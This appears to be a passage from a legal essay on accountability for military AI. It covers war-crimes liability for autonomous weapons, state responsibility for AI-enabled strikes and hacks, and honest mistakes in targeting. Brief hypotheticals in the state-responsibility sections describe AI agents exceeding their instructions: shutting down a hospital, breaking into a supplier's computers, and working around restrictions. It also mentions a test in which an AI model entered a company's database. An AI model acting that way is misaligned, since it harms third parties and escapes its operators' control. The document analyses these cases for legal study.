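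The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for software because every copy of a program shares the same flaws. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that a city's architecture causes all 100 strikes there to go wrong, and that otherwise none do. The average error rate is still 3 per cent, but the chance of any error in that city is also only 3 per cent. Or suppose that the errors are concentrated on schools with high walls, which the weapon gets wrong 60 per cent of the time. A general who knew that, and knew there was such a school in the target area, could not rely on the average.

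Bo adds that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how a system will perform in new circumstances. States also have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. Bo asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 per cent, or only at 70 per cent, and finds no settled answer.

### Ways of taking part in the crime

A prosecutor must also show how the accused took part in the crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists several forms of participation, which its drafters wrote with human participants in mind.

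**Direct perpetration** means carrying out the crime oneself. The clearest example in Coco is a military cyber specialist who secretly alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets, which the enemy then bombs. The specialist intended the deaths and used the weapon as a tool, so this is direct perpetration if tampering with the data counts as an attack.

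The general also used the weapon as a tool, but without the same intent. It is also unclear whether the strike on the school was the general's act. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who doubts that a court can always treat an attack caused by a system's failure as the act of its user. A defence lawyer could argue that the general launched the weapon but not this attack. An operator could also be a perpetrator by omission if they have a duty to stop the weapon, see it attacking civilians and deliberately let it continue. Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on such omissions as people increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out.

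**Perpetration through another person** covers a defendant who uses somebody else to commit a crime, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. The other person may be an innocent agent, like the five-year-old who delivers drugs in Abbott and Sarch's example. Several scholars would treat an autonomous weapon the same way. Coco disagrees because a weapon is an actual instrument, not a person used like one. Coco would therefore treat a general who used one to commit a crime as a direct perpetrator, but admits that the choice matters little because the general would be a perpetrator either way. One advantage of Coco's approach is that courts would not need to discuss the weapon's innocence.

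**Joint perpetration** applies to people who divide up the work of a crime. The ICC requires a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, and a contribution from each defendant without which the plan would fail. Coco adapts the school case to fit this test. In the adapted version, a data analyst, an engineer and the general deliberately work together. The analyst hides the weapon's false positives, the engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike.

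In ordinary weapons development, by contrast, an engineer may finish work on the system years before the war and never hear of the general. Some scholars have turned to an extended form of joint criminal enterprise. The Yugoslavia tribunal used this doctrine to convict members of a criminal plan of further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine, and its basis in customary law is doubtful. Coco also notes that it requires a person to commit the further crime. If the machine alone did the unplanned killing, there may be no further crime for the others to be responsible for.

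**Aiding and abetting** seems better suited to developers, because the help can come long before the crime and far from it. Under the Rome Statute, however, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that sells a faulty weapon for profit does not usually have that purpose. Other tribunals have required only that helpers knew they were assisting a crime. This is easier to prove, but knowing that the product sometimes fails is still not enough.

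Aiding also requires that somebody else committed the crime, a rule Ashton describes for accomplices. *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?* (Weigend, 2023) concludes that existing law cannot hold the weapon itself liable, so the weapon does not count as the one who committed the crime. This problem does not arise when people commit the final crime. Coco describes an intelligence officer who oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and who knows it could be misused. The government then uses the system's output to detain members of the flagged group. Officials carried out that persecution, so the officer may have aided it if the applicable law requires only knowledge.

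Article 25(3)(d) may also cover suppliers who lack the purpose needed for aiding. It applies to people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if they know that the group intends to commit it. A technology company that kept maintaining a system after learning that its client planned to use it for a massacre could fall under this rule. But the group must consist of people, so the rule does not apply when the software acted without a human criminal plan.

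*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter by Bo, treats control over the technology as the central issue for programmers generally. A programmer who released a weapon knowing that it mistook high walls for military fortifications had considerable control over that error, but much less over a general's decision to use the weapon in a city that nobody had tested it for.

### Command responsibility

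Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard means a commander can be guilty without the certainty that Article 30 requires. Crootof describes the standard that tribunals apply as something like gross or culpable negligence. If command responsibility could cover the general's use of the weapon, failing to investigate earlier errors might be enough for a conviction.

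Article 28 is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires subordinates who commit crimes, and a weapon cannot commit one. A commander also cannot punish a weapon, and may be unable to stop it if it reacts faster than people can. Coco adds that controlling a weapon differs from having authority over people, who can understand an order and refuse it.

Under Article 28, the general could still be responsible for failing to stop officers under the general's command who knowingly used the weapon to attack civilians. Article 28 would not apply if those officers honestly believed they were attacking an enemy compound, because they would normally have committed no war crime. Command responsibility is therefore least useful in the cases that cause the most concern, where everyone below the commander trusted a system that was wrong.

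### The dispute over the accountability gap

Scholars speak of an accountability gap when there is nobody to convict. Crootof gives the example of an armed autonomous vessel that patrols a fixed area for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. If nobody intended the sinking or recklessly risked it, nobody committed a war crime, however many passengers drowned. Crootof considers such accidents inevitable if states keep using autonomous weapons, and thinks it right that nobody should be criminally liable for them.

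This gap is narrower than it may sound. Crootof sees an easy case for prosecution when someone recklessly sends into a city a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Coco's general may well fit that description. The gap is wider at the ICC, because its judges now read Article 30 as excluding recklessness as well as pure accidents.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that there is a gap but denies that it counts against autonomous weapons in particular. As Bo reports his argument, soldiers already kill civilians by honest mistake, for example when they attack a vehicle they believe to be a tank. Reliable missiles also sometimes malfunction, and the law does not treat either kind of error as a war crime. Heller argues that autonomous weapons would be a concern only if they widened the existing gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

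Bo objects that nobody can make this comparison properly, because there are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets. Besides, most military AI works with people. Bo cites a report in +972 Magazine about Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as targets. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If Lavender marked a civilian and an officer approved the strike after such a check, it would make little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical.

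Bo also rejects the assumption that the existing gap is unavoidable. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan describe strikes after which everyone involved can feel blameless, because the analyst felt pressed to give a low casualty estimate and the commander relied on the analyst. AI could give each of them something else to blame. However, studies of aviation accidents found that investigators and courts kept focusing on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A junior operator who had 20 seconds to approve a target could be blamed in the same way.

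Heller is right that an honest mistake should excuse a person whether or not a machine contributed to it, but his comparison overlooks a difference in what commanders can know. An infantry commander never receives a report that the soldiers will misidentify 3 per cent of their targets, whereas a commander using a tested weapon might. Software could therefore narrow the gap by replacing a vague awareness that mistakes happen with a written warning that a particular person has read.

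Commanders may prefer not to receive that warning. Kwik (2026), in *I Plead Ignorance*, argues that the unpredictable and unintuitive behaviour of modern AI gives users more opportunities to remain ignorant of the risks, even after a weapon has harmed civilians. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after news of an incident, depending on whether they pursue an inquiry.

Kwik concludes that the law gives users a perverse incentive to neglect monitoring and post-battle analysis, although international humanitarian law requires them to take constant care. Suppose a commander hears that the weapon hit a bakery. An inquiry might show that it mistakes queues of people for military formations, and using it near a market would then be reckless. Without an inquiry, the commander can attribute the strike to bad luck, and a second mistake looks like negligence, which is generally not a war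 crime. Coco's general would have trouble using this defence after dismissing other people's concerns, but a general could protect the defence by making sure that nobody raised concerns in the first place.

### Lowering the standard of fault

Accepting recklessness at the ICC would make it easier to convict the general in Coco's case. Greipl sees value in this because it would encourage developers and users to adopt clear standards for how predictable and explainable a system must be before anyone uses it. Because the court must treat defendants equally, the change could not be limited to AI and would make convictions easier in other cases too. It also would not solve the problem Kwik describes, that a person who has avoided learning about a risk can still deny having seen it.

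Under a negligence standard, defendants would not benefit from staying ignorant, because courts would judge them by what a careful person would have found out. Coco suggests that this standard could cover people who design or deploy AI systems without enough caution. But states deliberately set the threshold for war crimes high, and a negligence rule could put an officer who forgot to order a check in the same legal category as one who shelled a market on purpose.

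A separate and less serious offence would avoid that. Commentators have long debated whether command responsibility is an offence of this kind, in which commanders are guilty of failing to act, not of the killing itself. Coco thinks that such an offence could develop into a broader duty to take feasible measures against crimes, including those involving AI, though this would require considerable legal development. A separate offence looks like the most promising criminal remedy, since it would punish the general for ignoring the warnings without claiming that the general wanted to kill children.

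In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) prefer that judges adapt the existing doctrines. They propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander could be responsible for them under command responsibility. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. They also propose "digital co-perpetrators", a concept under which people would be liable if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely.

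The first proposal would apply the "should have known" standard to AI, which would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. But the standard requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and calling software a subordinate does not establish that it committed one. Judges would have to decide either that software can have a guilty mind or that it does not need one, and the ICC's duty to interpret its statute strictly makes both difficult. A procurement officer who bought a system two years earlier also seems unlikely to have effective control over it. The second proposal sets a low threshold for liability, because attacking with any imperfect weapon creates a higher risk of an unlawful death than not attacking. Unless it also required the risk to be serious and unjustified, it could cover almost every use of AI in targeting.

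Strict liability would go further by not requiring fault. Coco reports a proposal by the legal scholar Christine Carpenter to apply it to "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks, a category that would depend on the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate it and how uncommon the activity is. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove what anyone knew, but a general who had checked the target carefully would be as guilty as one who had ignored warnings. Scharf and Bazzy prefer their own approach over strict liability. Crootof notes that a court once held a commander strictly liable for crimes by subordinates, but later tribunals rejected that approach.

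The unfairness largely disappears if liability leads to compensation rather than prison. Crootof's main proposal is to recognise "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which the state would be responsible even when no individual was criminally at fault. Domestic tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs, developed similarly when machines began injuring large numbers of strangers during the Industrial Revolution. Crootof considers autonomous weapons too useful to prohibit, but dangerous enough that their victims need a remedy.

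War torts would suit the cruise ship case because the passengers' families could receive compensation without anyone being wrongly blamed. They would be a poor substitute for prosecuting Coco's general, since a state can compensate a reckless officer's victims and leave that officer in command. Governments may not welcome war torts. Crootof cites research showing that states had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few had entered into force.

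## When a state answers for what its AI system does

War torts would be new law, but a state can already be responsible for an unlawful strike that no court could punish as a crime. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (United Nations, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

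Lawyers check these conditions separately. An air force's accurate strike on an enemy barracks is attributable to the state but breaks no rule of targeting. A private citizen who bombs a foreign embassy commits a crime, but the bombing is not normally an act of the citizen's state. Attribution depends on how the people involved were connected to the state, whatever fault the obligation requires. The rules apply differently to the autonomous weapon that Coco's general sent into the city, targeting software that an army buys from a contractor, and an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers on a state's behalf.

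### Soldiers, officials and contractors

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Organs include the armed forces, ministries, courts, police and intelligence services, and an official's rank makes no difference. The general's attack on the city was therefore an act of the general's state.

The rule may be even wider in war. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a warring party responsible "for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) reports that some commentators take this to include what soldiers do in a private capacity, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is a party to the Hague Convention of 1907, which contains the same sentence.

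Article 4 usually covers the contractor's software too. If an officer approves a target that the software proposed and the air force bombs it, the strike is an act of the air force, whoever wrote the program. Buying the software is also an act of the state. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) argues that a government must test what it buys against its international obligations, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. On this view, a state could break the law by acquiring a system carelessly, even before the system harmed anyone.

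Article 5 can make a state responsible for what a contractor's own staff do. It covers people and companies outside the state's organs when the state's law empowers them to exercise public authority and they are doing so at the time. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a private security firm whose guards run a prison. The rule would probably also cover a company whose employees selected targets or launched weapons under a legal mandate, or a firm that a statute authorised to break into foreign networks with its own AI agent. It would not cover a company that only writes and maintains software, because selling a product to a government is not an exercise of public authority.

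Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when its organs, or those exercising public authority under Article 5, exceed their powers or ignore instructions, as long as they act in their official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, an arbitral commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican officers shot a French citizen who had refused to give them money, because they had used their position and military means. A general who sent the weapon into the city against orders would also be acting for the state, but an intelligence officer who took home a copy of the hacking agent to empty a neighbour's bank account would not. Some of the writing on AI overlooks that the rule concerns people who exceed their authority, not machines that behave unexpectedly.

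### Hackers acting for a state

Governments often leave hacking to private groups, which makes it easier to deny involvement. Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the people who carried it out were in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simpler case. If an intelligence officer pays a criminal group to break into a particular power company's systems with an AI agent, the break-in is an act of the officer's state.

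Control is harder to establish. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court did not treat the contras' violations of humanitarian law as American acts, because that would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. It did hold the United States responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours, because the people who laid the mines were paid by the United States and acted on its instructions.

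The ICJ confirmed this test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. The court required instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred, so general support for the Bosnian Serb army was not enough. A state that gave hackers a general-purpose agent and let them choose their own victims would be in much the same position as the United States was with the contras.

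The Yugoslavia tribunal proposed a looser test in 1999. It required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state supported the group and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, considers this test better suited to AI, because opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. But the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, so relying on it in a claim before that court would be risky.

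Zigane's reason is also less convincing for hackers than it may seem, because an opaque model hides how the machine chose its actions but not what officials asked the hackers to do. Software could even make direction easier to prove. If a state gave the hackers an agent with a list of targets written into it, anyone who recovered a copy would have a record of the instructions.

The agent might also do more than the state wanted. Suppose officials told the group to steal a power company's documents, and its agent also shut down a hospital on the same network. Article 7 does not apply here because, as Gaeta points out, it does not cover people whose link to the state comes from Article 8. The Commission's commentary distinguishes conduct that was incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. The hospital shutdown looks incidental, since it happened during the break-in.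 If the agent had gone on to mine cryptocurrency on a university's computers in another country, the state would have a stronger defence. The commentary adds that if the state had effective control of the operation, it does not matter that its instructions were ignored.

A state would find it much harder to argue that an operation was somebody else's if its own officials had run the AI agent. That would have been the case if a military cyber unit had conducted the test in which Claude Mythos 5 entered a real company's database.

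A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards, under Article 11, if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but held that the continuing occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. A government that merely welcomed a hack would not be responsible for it under Article 11, but one that declared the operation its own and kept using the stolen access probably would be. The same would apply if a contractor's staff launched an unauthorised strike and the defence ministry then claimed it as part of its campaign. Article 11 would add nothing in the case of the general's weapon, because Article 4 already covers the attack.

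A state that supplies AI to another state may also be responsible under Article 16 if it knowingly helps that state commit a wrongful act, although the other state remains responsible for the act itself. Boutin gives the example of a state that passes AI-generated targets to an ally for verification and learns from repeated errors that the ally is attacking them without checking. Zigane argues that American aid to Israel meets the conditions of Article 16, partly because UN reports had put Washington on notice of violations involving AI. However, helping an ally to fight does not by itself prove an intention to facilitate the wrongful act, which Zigane says Article 16 also requires.

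### Whether autonomy breaks the link

Articles 4 to 8 concern the conduct of people or bodies made up of people, so scholars disagree about how they apply to machines that act with little human involvement. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines a military base near the front line with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection and ignoring the warnings. In one version, a fully autonomous system fires at them without human approval. Pacholska uses "fully autonomous" to mean that the weapon can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework, which no weapon could do at the time.

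The legal scholar Jaemin Lee doubts that the state would necessarily be responsible. According to Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Lee argues that AI may eventually escape human control to such an extent that it would be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions they neither knew about nor controlled. Lee suggests addressing this by treating the system itself as an "organ" or "entity" if the state has delegated authority to it. Pacholska cites a few other scholars who think a machine's actions cannot be attributed to a state without direct and effective control over the machine.

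Boutin starts from a similar concern but reaches a different result, arguing that human conduct must have helped to cause the breach. An operator who can see the target and uses AI only as a visual aid clearly meets this condition. An operator watching an air defence system in automatic mode may have too little time to affect what it does, so Boutin relies on the conduct of the officials who deployed it and set its limits. Boutin treats decision-support systems the same way if the person approving targets cannot really assess them.

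A future AI system might be so independent that its behaviour has only a weak connection to any human decision. Boutin suggests treating such a system as an agent under the state's direction or control, within the meaning of Article 8. Boutin is uneasy about this because it implies that a machine can be an independent agent, and Boutin would prefer to preserve the human role. Verfassungsblog describes Boutin as absolving the state in this case, but Boutin concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility.

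Gaeta argues that a weapon's autonomy does not affect attribution. The armed forces launched the attack and used the weapon to carry it out, so if it hit the wrong people, that was a result of their attack. Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an automatic air defence system is a sufficient link to the harm, the decision to deploy a more autonomous weapon should be too.

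More fundamentally, the Commission did not make causation a condition of attribution. Its rapporteur, Roberto Ago, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A state cannot physically act, so the law has to specify whose acts count as its own. In Gaeta's view, attribution depends on whether the people who deployed the system were performing a function of the state.

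Pacholska agrees that existing law makes the state responsible for the shooting at the base. The commander is a state organ and should not have used a weapon without being able to foresee that it would attack only lawful targets. But Pacholska worries about cases where a complex weapon malfunctions even though it passed its legal review and the commander deployed it in conditions like those of its tests. It seems unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on finding that this commander did wrong.

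Pacholska therefore proposes attributing the weapon's conduct directly to the state. The idea draws on a 1949 ICJ opinion, which defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the UN acts. Pacholska would read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and extend the word "agent" to machines, without giving them rights or legal personality. Pacholska presents this as a proposal for future law.

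Gaeta's position fits the text best. Article 4 requires conduct by a state organ and sets no condition on how well the organ controlled its equipment. Control appears in Article 8, as a link between the state and people outside its apparatus. Lee turns it into a requirement about the link between people and their tools. Gunners lose control of a shell when they fire it, but the shelling is still their army's conduct if the shell lands in the wrong village.

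The proposals to treat the machine as an organ or agent are more difficult to reconcile with the wording. Article 4 refers to a "person or entity", which the commentary explains as natural or legal persons, including public bodies, and software is neither a natural nor a legal person. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", so Boutin's suggestion for future systems faces the same obstacle. Boutin also mentions Article 7 as a way to cover a system that exceeds its instructions, but that rule does not apply to conduct attributed under Article 8. Article 11 avoids the problem because it refers only to "conduct", so a state that adopted a machine's act could be responsible for it even if the act could not otherwise be attributed to anyone.

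Pacholska's concern about fairness is reasonable, but it does not require a new rule of attribution. An attack can be treated as the state's act without blaming the commander, and a state can accept responsibility without disciplining anyone. The concern is stronger if the only breach was a failure to take precautions, because a finding against the state would imply that somebody had been careless. Boutin's scenarios are useful in those cases because investigators can use them to look beyond the operator to the officials who bought the system or set its limits.

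States have mostly spoken in general terms. In 2022, the CCW's expert group affirmed that every internationally wrongful act entails responsibility, including acts that involve autonomous weapons. That does not settle the dispute, because an act is wrongful only if it is attributable to a state. A non-binding document from a 2024 summit on military AI came closer to settling it by stating that responsibility can never pass to machines. A practical reason to reject Lee's view is that, if loss of control ended attribution, a state could reduce its responsibility by using weapons that it controlled less well.

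Gaeta's argument is easiest to apply when someone has launched an attack. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to order spare parts, and the agent breaks into a foreign supplier's computers to check its stock. Gaeta's approach would still attribute the conduct to the state, because officials deployed the agent for a state function. But the officials did not attack anyone, and a court might doubt that they had breached any obligation.

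International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes two tests that could help at that stage. The test for factual causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, and the test for legal causation is whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A ministry that knew its agent tended to work around restrictions would have trouble calling the break-in unforeseeable.

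### Proving whose act it was

A claimant state must still prove the facts. Attributing an air strike may be fairly easy, because few countries have the aircraft or missiles and wreckage can show which were used. The AI's opacity matters little for attribution, since the claimant only has to show whose forces launched the weapon. It matters more for proving a breach, which may require evidence of what the software detected and what its users knew.

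Much of that evidence is secret. Gaeta notes that international law has no precise rules requiring states to disclose how they conduct military operations, and warns that opaque AI would add a second "black box" to this secrecy. In the Bosnian case, parts of the minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council had been blacked out, and the ICJ declined Bosnia's request to order Serbia to produce unedited copies. The court also required fully conclusive evidence because genocide is such a grave charge. It can be more flexible when the opposing state holds the evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it allowed the United Kingdom to rely on inferences about mines in Albanian waters, provided that they left no room for reasonable doubt.

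Cyber operations are harder to trace. Investigators have to connect the damage to a program, the program to the people who ran it, and those people to a state. An AI agent can work through rented servers in several countries. If it uses a widely available model, criminals and rival governments may have the same tool. The model provider's account records might be the best evidence, but a foreign government or court may not be able to obtain them.

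Gaeta discusses a proposal to treat autonomous cyber agents as agents of the state and require them to carry signatures or watermarks showing whether they are civilian or military. This might help with operations a state is willing to acknowledge, but a state that wanted to hide its role would leave out the mark or copy another country's.

### Stopping, guarantees and reparation

A responsible state must end the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, and offer assurances and guarantees that it will not happen again if circumstances require. Boutin considers these duties particularly relevant to AI. After a strike on a school, the flawed software that misidentified it may still be running on hundreds of other weapons. A useful guarantee might commit the army to withdraw that version, retrain and retest it, and keep it away from populated areas until it passes. If the fault lay in an outdated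 database, as it apparently did at Minab, the army would need to check the other entries as well as correct the wrong one.

The state must also make full reparation for the injury it caused, which can take three forms.

- **Restitution** restores the situation that existed before the wrong, unless that is impossible or would be wholly disproportionate. After a hack, it could mean returning stolen files and restoring disabled systems.
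- **Compensation** covers financially assessable damage that restitution does not make good. For the children killed at the school, restitution is impossible, so compensation would be the main material remedy.
- **Satisfaction** addresses injury that money cannot repair, for example through an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

A state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused, so causation matters even though it is not part of attribution. If a hacking agent shut down a power grid, a court would have to decide whether the state should pay for spoiled food, deaths in hospitals and lost business abroad. Weak evidence can reduce an award sharply. In 2022, the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage from an armed conflict, after Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

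Compensation normally goes to the injured state, and victims' families usually have no international court in which to sue. Governments also make payments without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska observes that they do this even after obvious violations, so a payment is weak evidence of whether a strike was lawful. The money can help a family, but it does not give them an acknowledgement of wrongdoing or a guarantee against another strike.

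The basic rules of international humanitarian law protect interests that all states share, so under Article 48 even a state that suffered no injury can demand that the violation stop and that the victims receive reparation. Zigane argues that Article 54 also entitles such states to take measures of their own, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons or restricting access to digital infrastructure. However, the article only preserves whatever "lawful measures" states may already take, without settling what those are. Zigane acknowledges that alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to use such measures.

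A claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. The United States announced in 1985, while Nicaragua's case was still pending, that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. A claim over Minab would therefore need another basis, such as a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute.

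## Which violations by a state require intent, and how mistakes count

Even with jurisdiction over the Minab strike and proof that American forces fired the missiles, a court would have to find that the strike broke a rule binding on the United States. Whether it broke some of these rules depends on what the people responsible meant to do or believed they were hitting.

The law of state responsibility does not itself require fault, so whether a violation requires intent depends on the particular obligation. A state that promised to destroy its landmines by a certain date breaks its promise if it misses the date, however hard it tried. At the other extreme, killing members of an ethnic group is not genocide unless the killers intend to destroy the group. The main rules that a state could break by using military AI differ widely in the intent they require.

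| Rule | Mental element | Effect of an honest and reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks directed at civilians | Disputed, but some courts and states require an intention to attack civilians | Probably no violation |
| No indiscriminate attacks | No intent to harm civilians needed; the attack must be aimed at a specific military objective, with a weapon capable of hitting it | May help if the state had good reason to think the weapon was accurate enough |
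| Proportionality | No intent needed; depends on the civilian harm that the attacker expected or should have expected | No violation if the forecast was reasonable |
| Precautions | No intent needed; depends on whether the attacker took all feasible care | No violation if the attacker took that care |
| Ban on the use of force | None stated in the UN Charter | Disputed; possibly an excuse in an emergency |
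| Genocide | Intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part | No genocide if the mistake explains the killings |

A state can violate the rules on proportionality and precautions even if its intentions are good. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal tested proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Indiscriminate attacks do not require malice either. Firing highly inaccurate rockets into a city to hit a barracks is unlawful even if the gunners do not want to hit houses.

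Because these standards apply to the moment of decision, civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that a rocket attack can destroy civilian housing without being indiscriminate. Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, is concerned that courts and investigators increasingly judge attacks differently from the soldiers who plan them.

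### Honest and reasonable mistakes in targeting

In a second version of Pacholska's story of the military base, the defence system cannot fire without approval. It identifies the fleeing villagers as a threat, and the commander asks human sentries for confirmation. The sentries believe that the group is hostile, so the commander authorises an attack that targets the villagers, although nobody means to attack civilians.

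Lawyers disagree about whether this violates the principle of distinction. Some consider the rule purely objective. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians the object of attack and does not mention the attacker's state of mind, whereas the related war crime requires the attacker to act "wilfully". If the basic rule already required intent, "wilfully" would seem unnecessary.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic disagrees. In a submission about the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, he and Sangeeta Shah argued that directing an attack at someone implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate. Milanovic applies this only to attackers who took all feasible precautions and honestly believed their target was military.

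Pacholska finds modest support for this view in court decisions and state practice. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, the English High Court described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Israel has called a commander's intent critical to the rule. Under New Zealand's military manual, an attack on a civilian place is not unlawful if the commander honestly believed it was a military target. The American manual requires good-faith decisions based on the information available at the time.

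None of this is conclusive. The commission was considering damage from shelling, not attackers who had misidentified a target. The High Court case concerned arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and the parties mainly disputed what counts as a serious violation. But Pacholska found no clear practice supporting the opposite view, and concludes that one can defend the position that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation.

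A careless attacker violates the duty of precautions on either view, so the disagreement matters most when everyone was careful and civilians died anyway. In that case, the attacking state would owe reparation to the injured state on the objective view, but on Milanovic's view it would owe nothing under the ordinary rules, although it might choose to pay the families.

Governments do not always explain how they distinguish an error from a violation. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US forces had mistaken for a building under Taliban control. *Mistakes in War* (Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, 2024) recounts that the military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. The investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures, and found that the crew did not know they were firing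 on a hospital. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* criticises the investigators for citing no authority that distinguishes human error from a violation of the law of war.

Pacholska cites the same investigation as an example of the common view that hitting civilians after failing to take feasible precautions violates both the rule on precautions and the rule of distinction. On that view, the United States broke both rules even if nobody wanted to attack a hospital.

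### When the officer trusts the software

According to Pacholska, the legal question is whether the commander did enough to verify the target, whether the wrong information came from an advanced AI system or a human sentry. This is a sensible starting point, but it can be harder to judge whether it was reasonable to trust a classifier than a sentry.

Suppose a city has 1,000 walled buildings, of which 20 are enemy compounds and the rest are civilian. A classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of the compounds and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilian buildings. On average, it will flag 19 compounds and about 29 civilian buildings, so only about 39 per cent of its alerts will be correct. An officer who has heard only the 3 per cent figure might honestly think that an alert is almost certainly right. The system's testers could easily have explained why that belief is wrong.

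The beliefs that count are most naturally those of the people who plan or decide on an attack, because they have the duty to verify the target. The classifier's output is not a belief held by the state, any more than a faulty radar reading is. New Zealand's manual refers to the information available to the commander, and the United Kingdom's declaration on joining Additional Protocol I refers to information from all sources reasonably available to commanders.

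Neither wording clearly covers a case where someone in the government knew of the problem but the person who made the mistake did not. Engineers at the defence ministry might know that the classifier confuses schools with compounds, but never tell the officer who uses it. The officer's mistake could then be honest and reasonable even though the state had the information needed to prevent it.

The engineers' conduct also matters, even if the officer acted in good faith, because they too are part of the state. Bo and colleagues distinguish the fundamental rules on how to fight from supporting duties that help armed forces obey them, some of which also apply in peacetime. A state must ensure that its own forces respect IHL, which can involve supervision, training and legal advice. These duties fall on many people at different stages. If the ministry deployed a classifier without disclosing a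 known flaw, that failure could breach one of these duties even if the officer's attack did not violate the rule of distinction.

The same reasoning applies to the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike. Even if the officers who chose the target reasonably relied on it, the government would still have to explain why the changes an analyst had reportedly recorded never reached them.

A state might also argue that its software suffered a technical error. Pacholska notes that lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from such an error as a breach of IHL. They usually regard a mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it impossible to comply. An overlooked design fault is different, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons can be used lawfully. Pacholska leaves open how to classify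 wrong intelligence from an AI system, but warns against excusing every AI failure as a technical error.

That warning is well founded. A missile with a broken fin no longer works as designed, but a classifier that confuses schools with compounds may be doing exactly what it learned to do. If tests had already measured how often it makes this error, the state could not plausibly call the next one unforeseen.

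### Lavender in Gaza

One of the most detailed accounts of AI-supported targeting, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that, according to the officers, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds checking each target.

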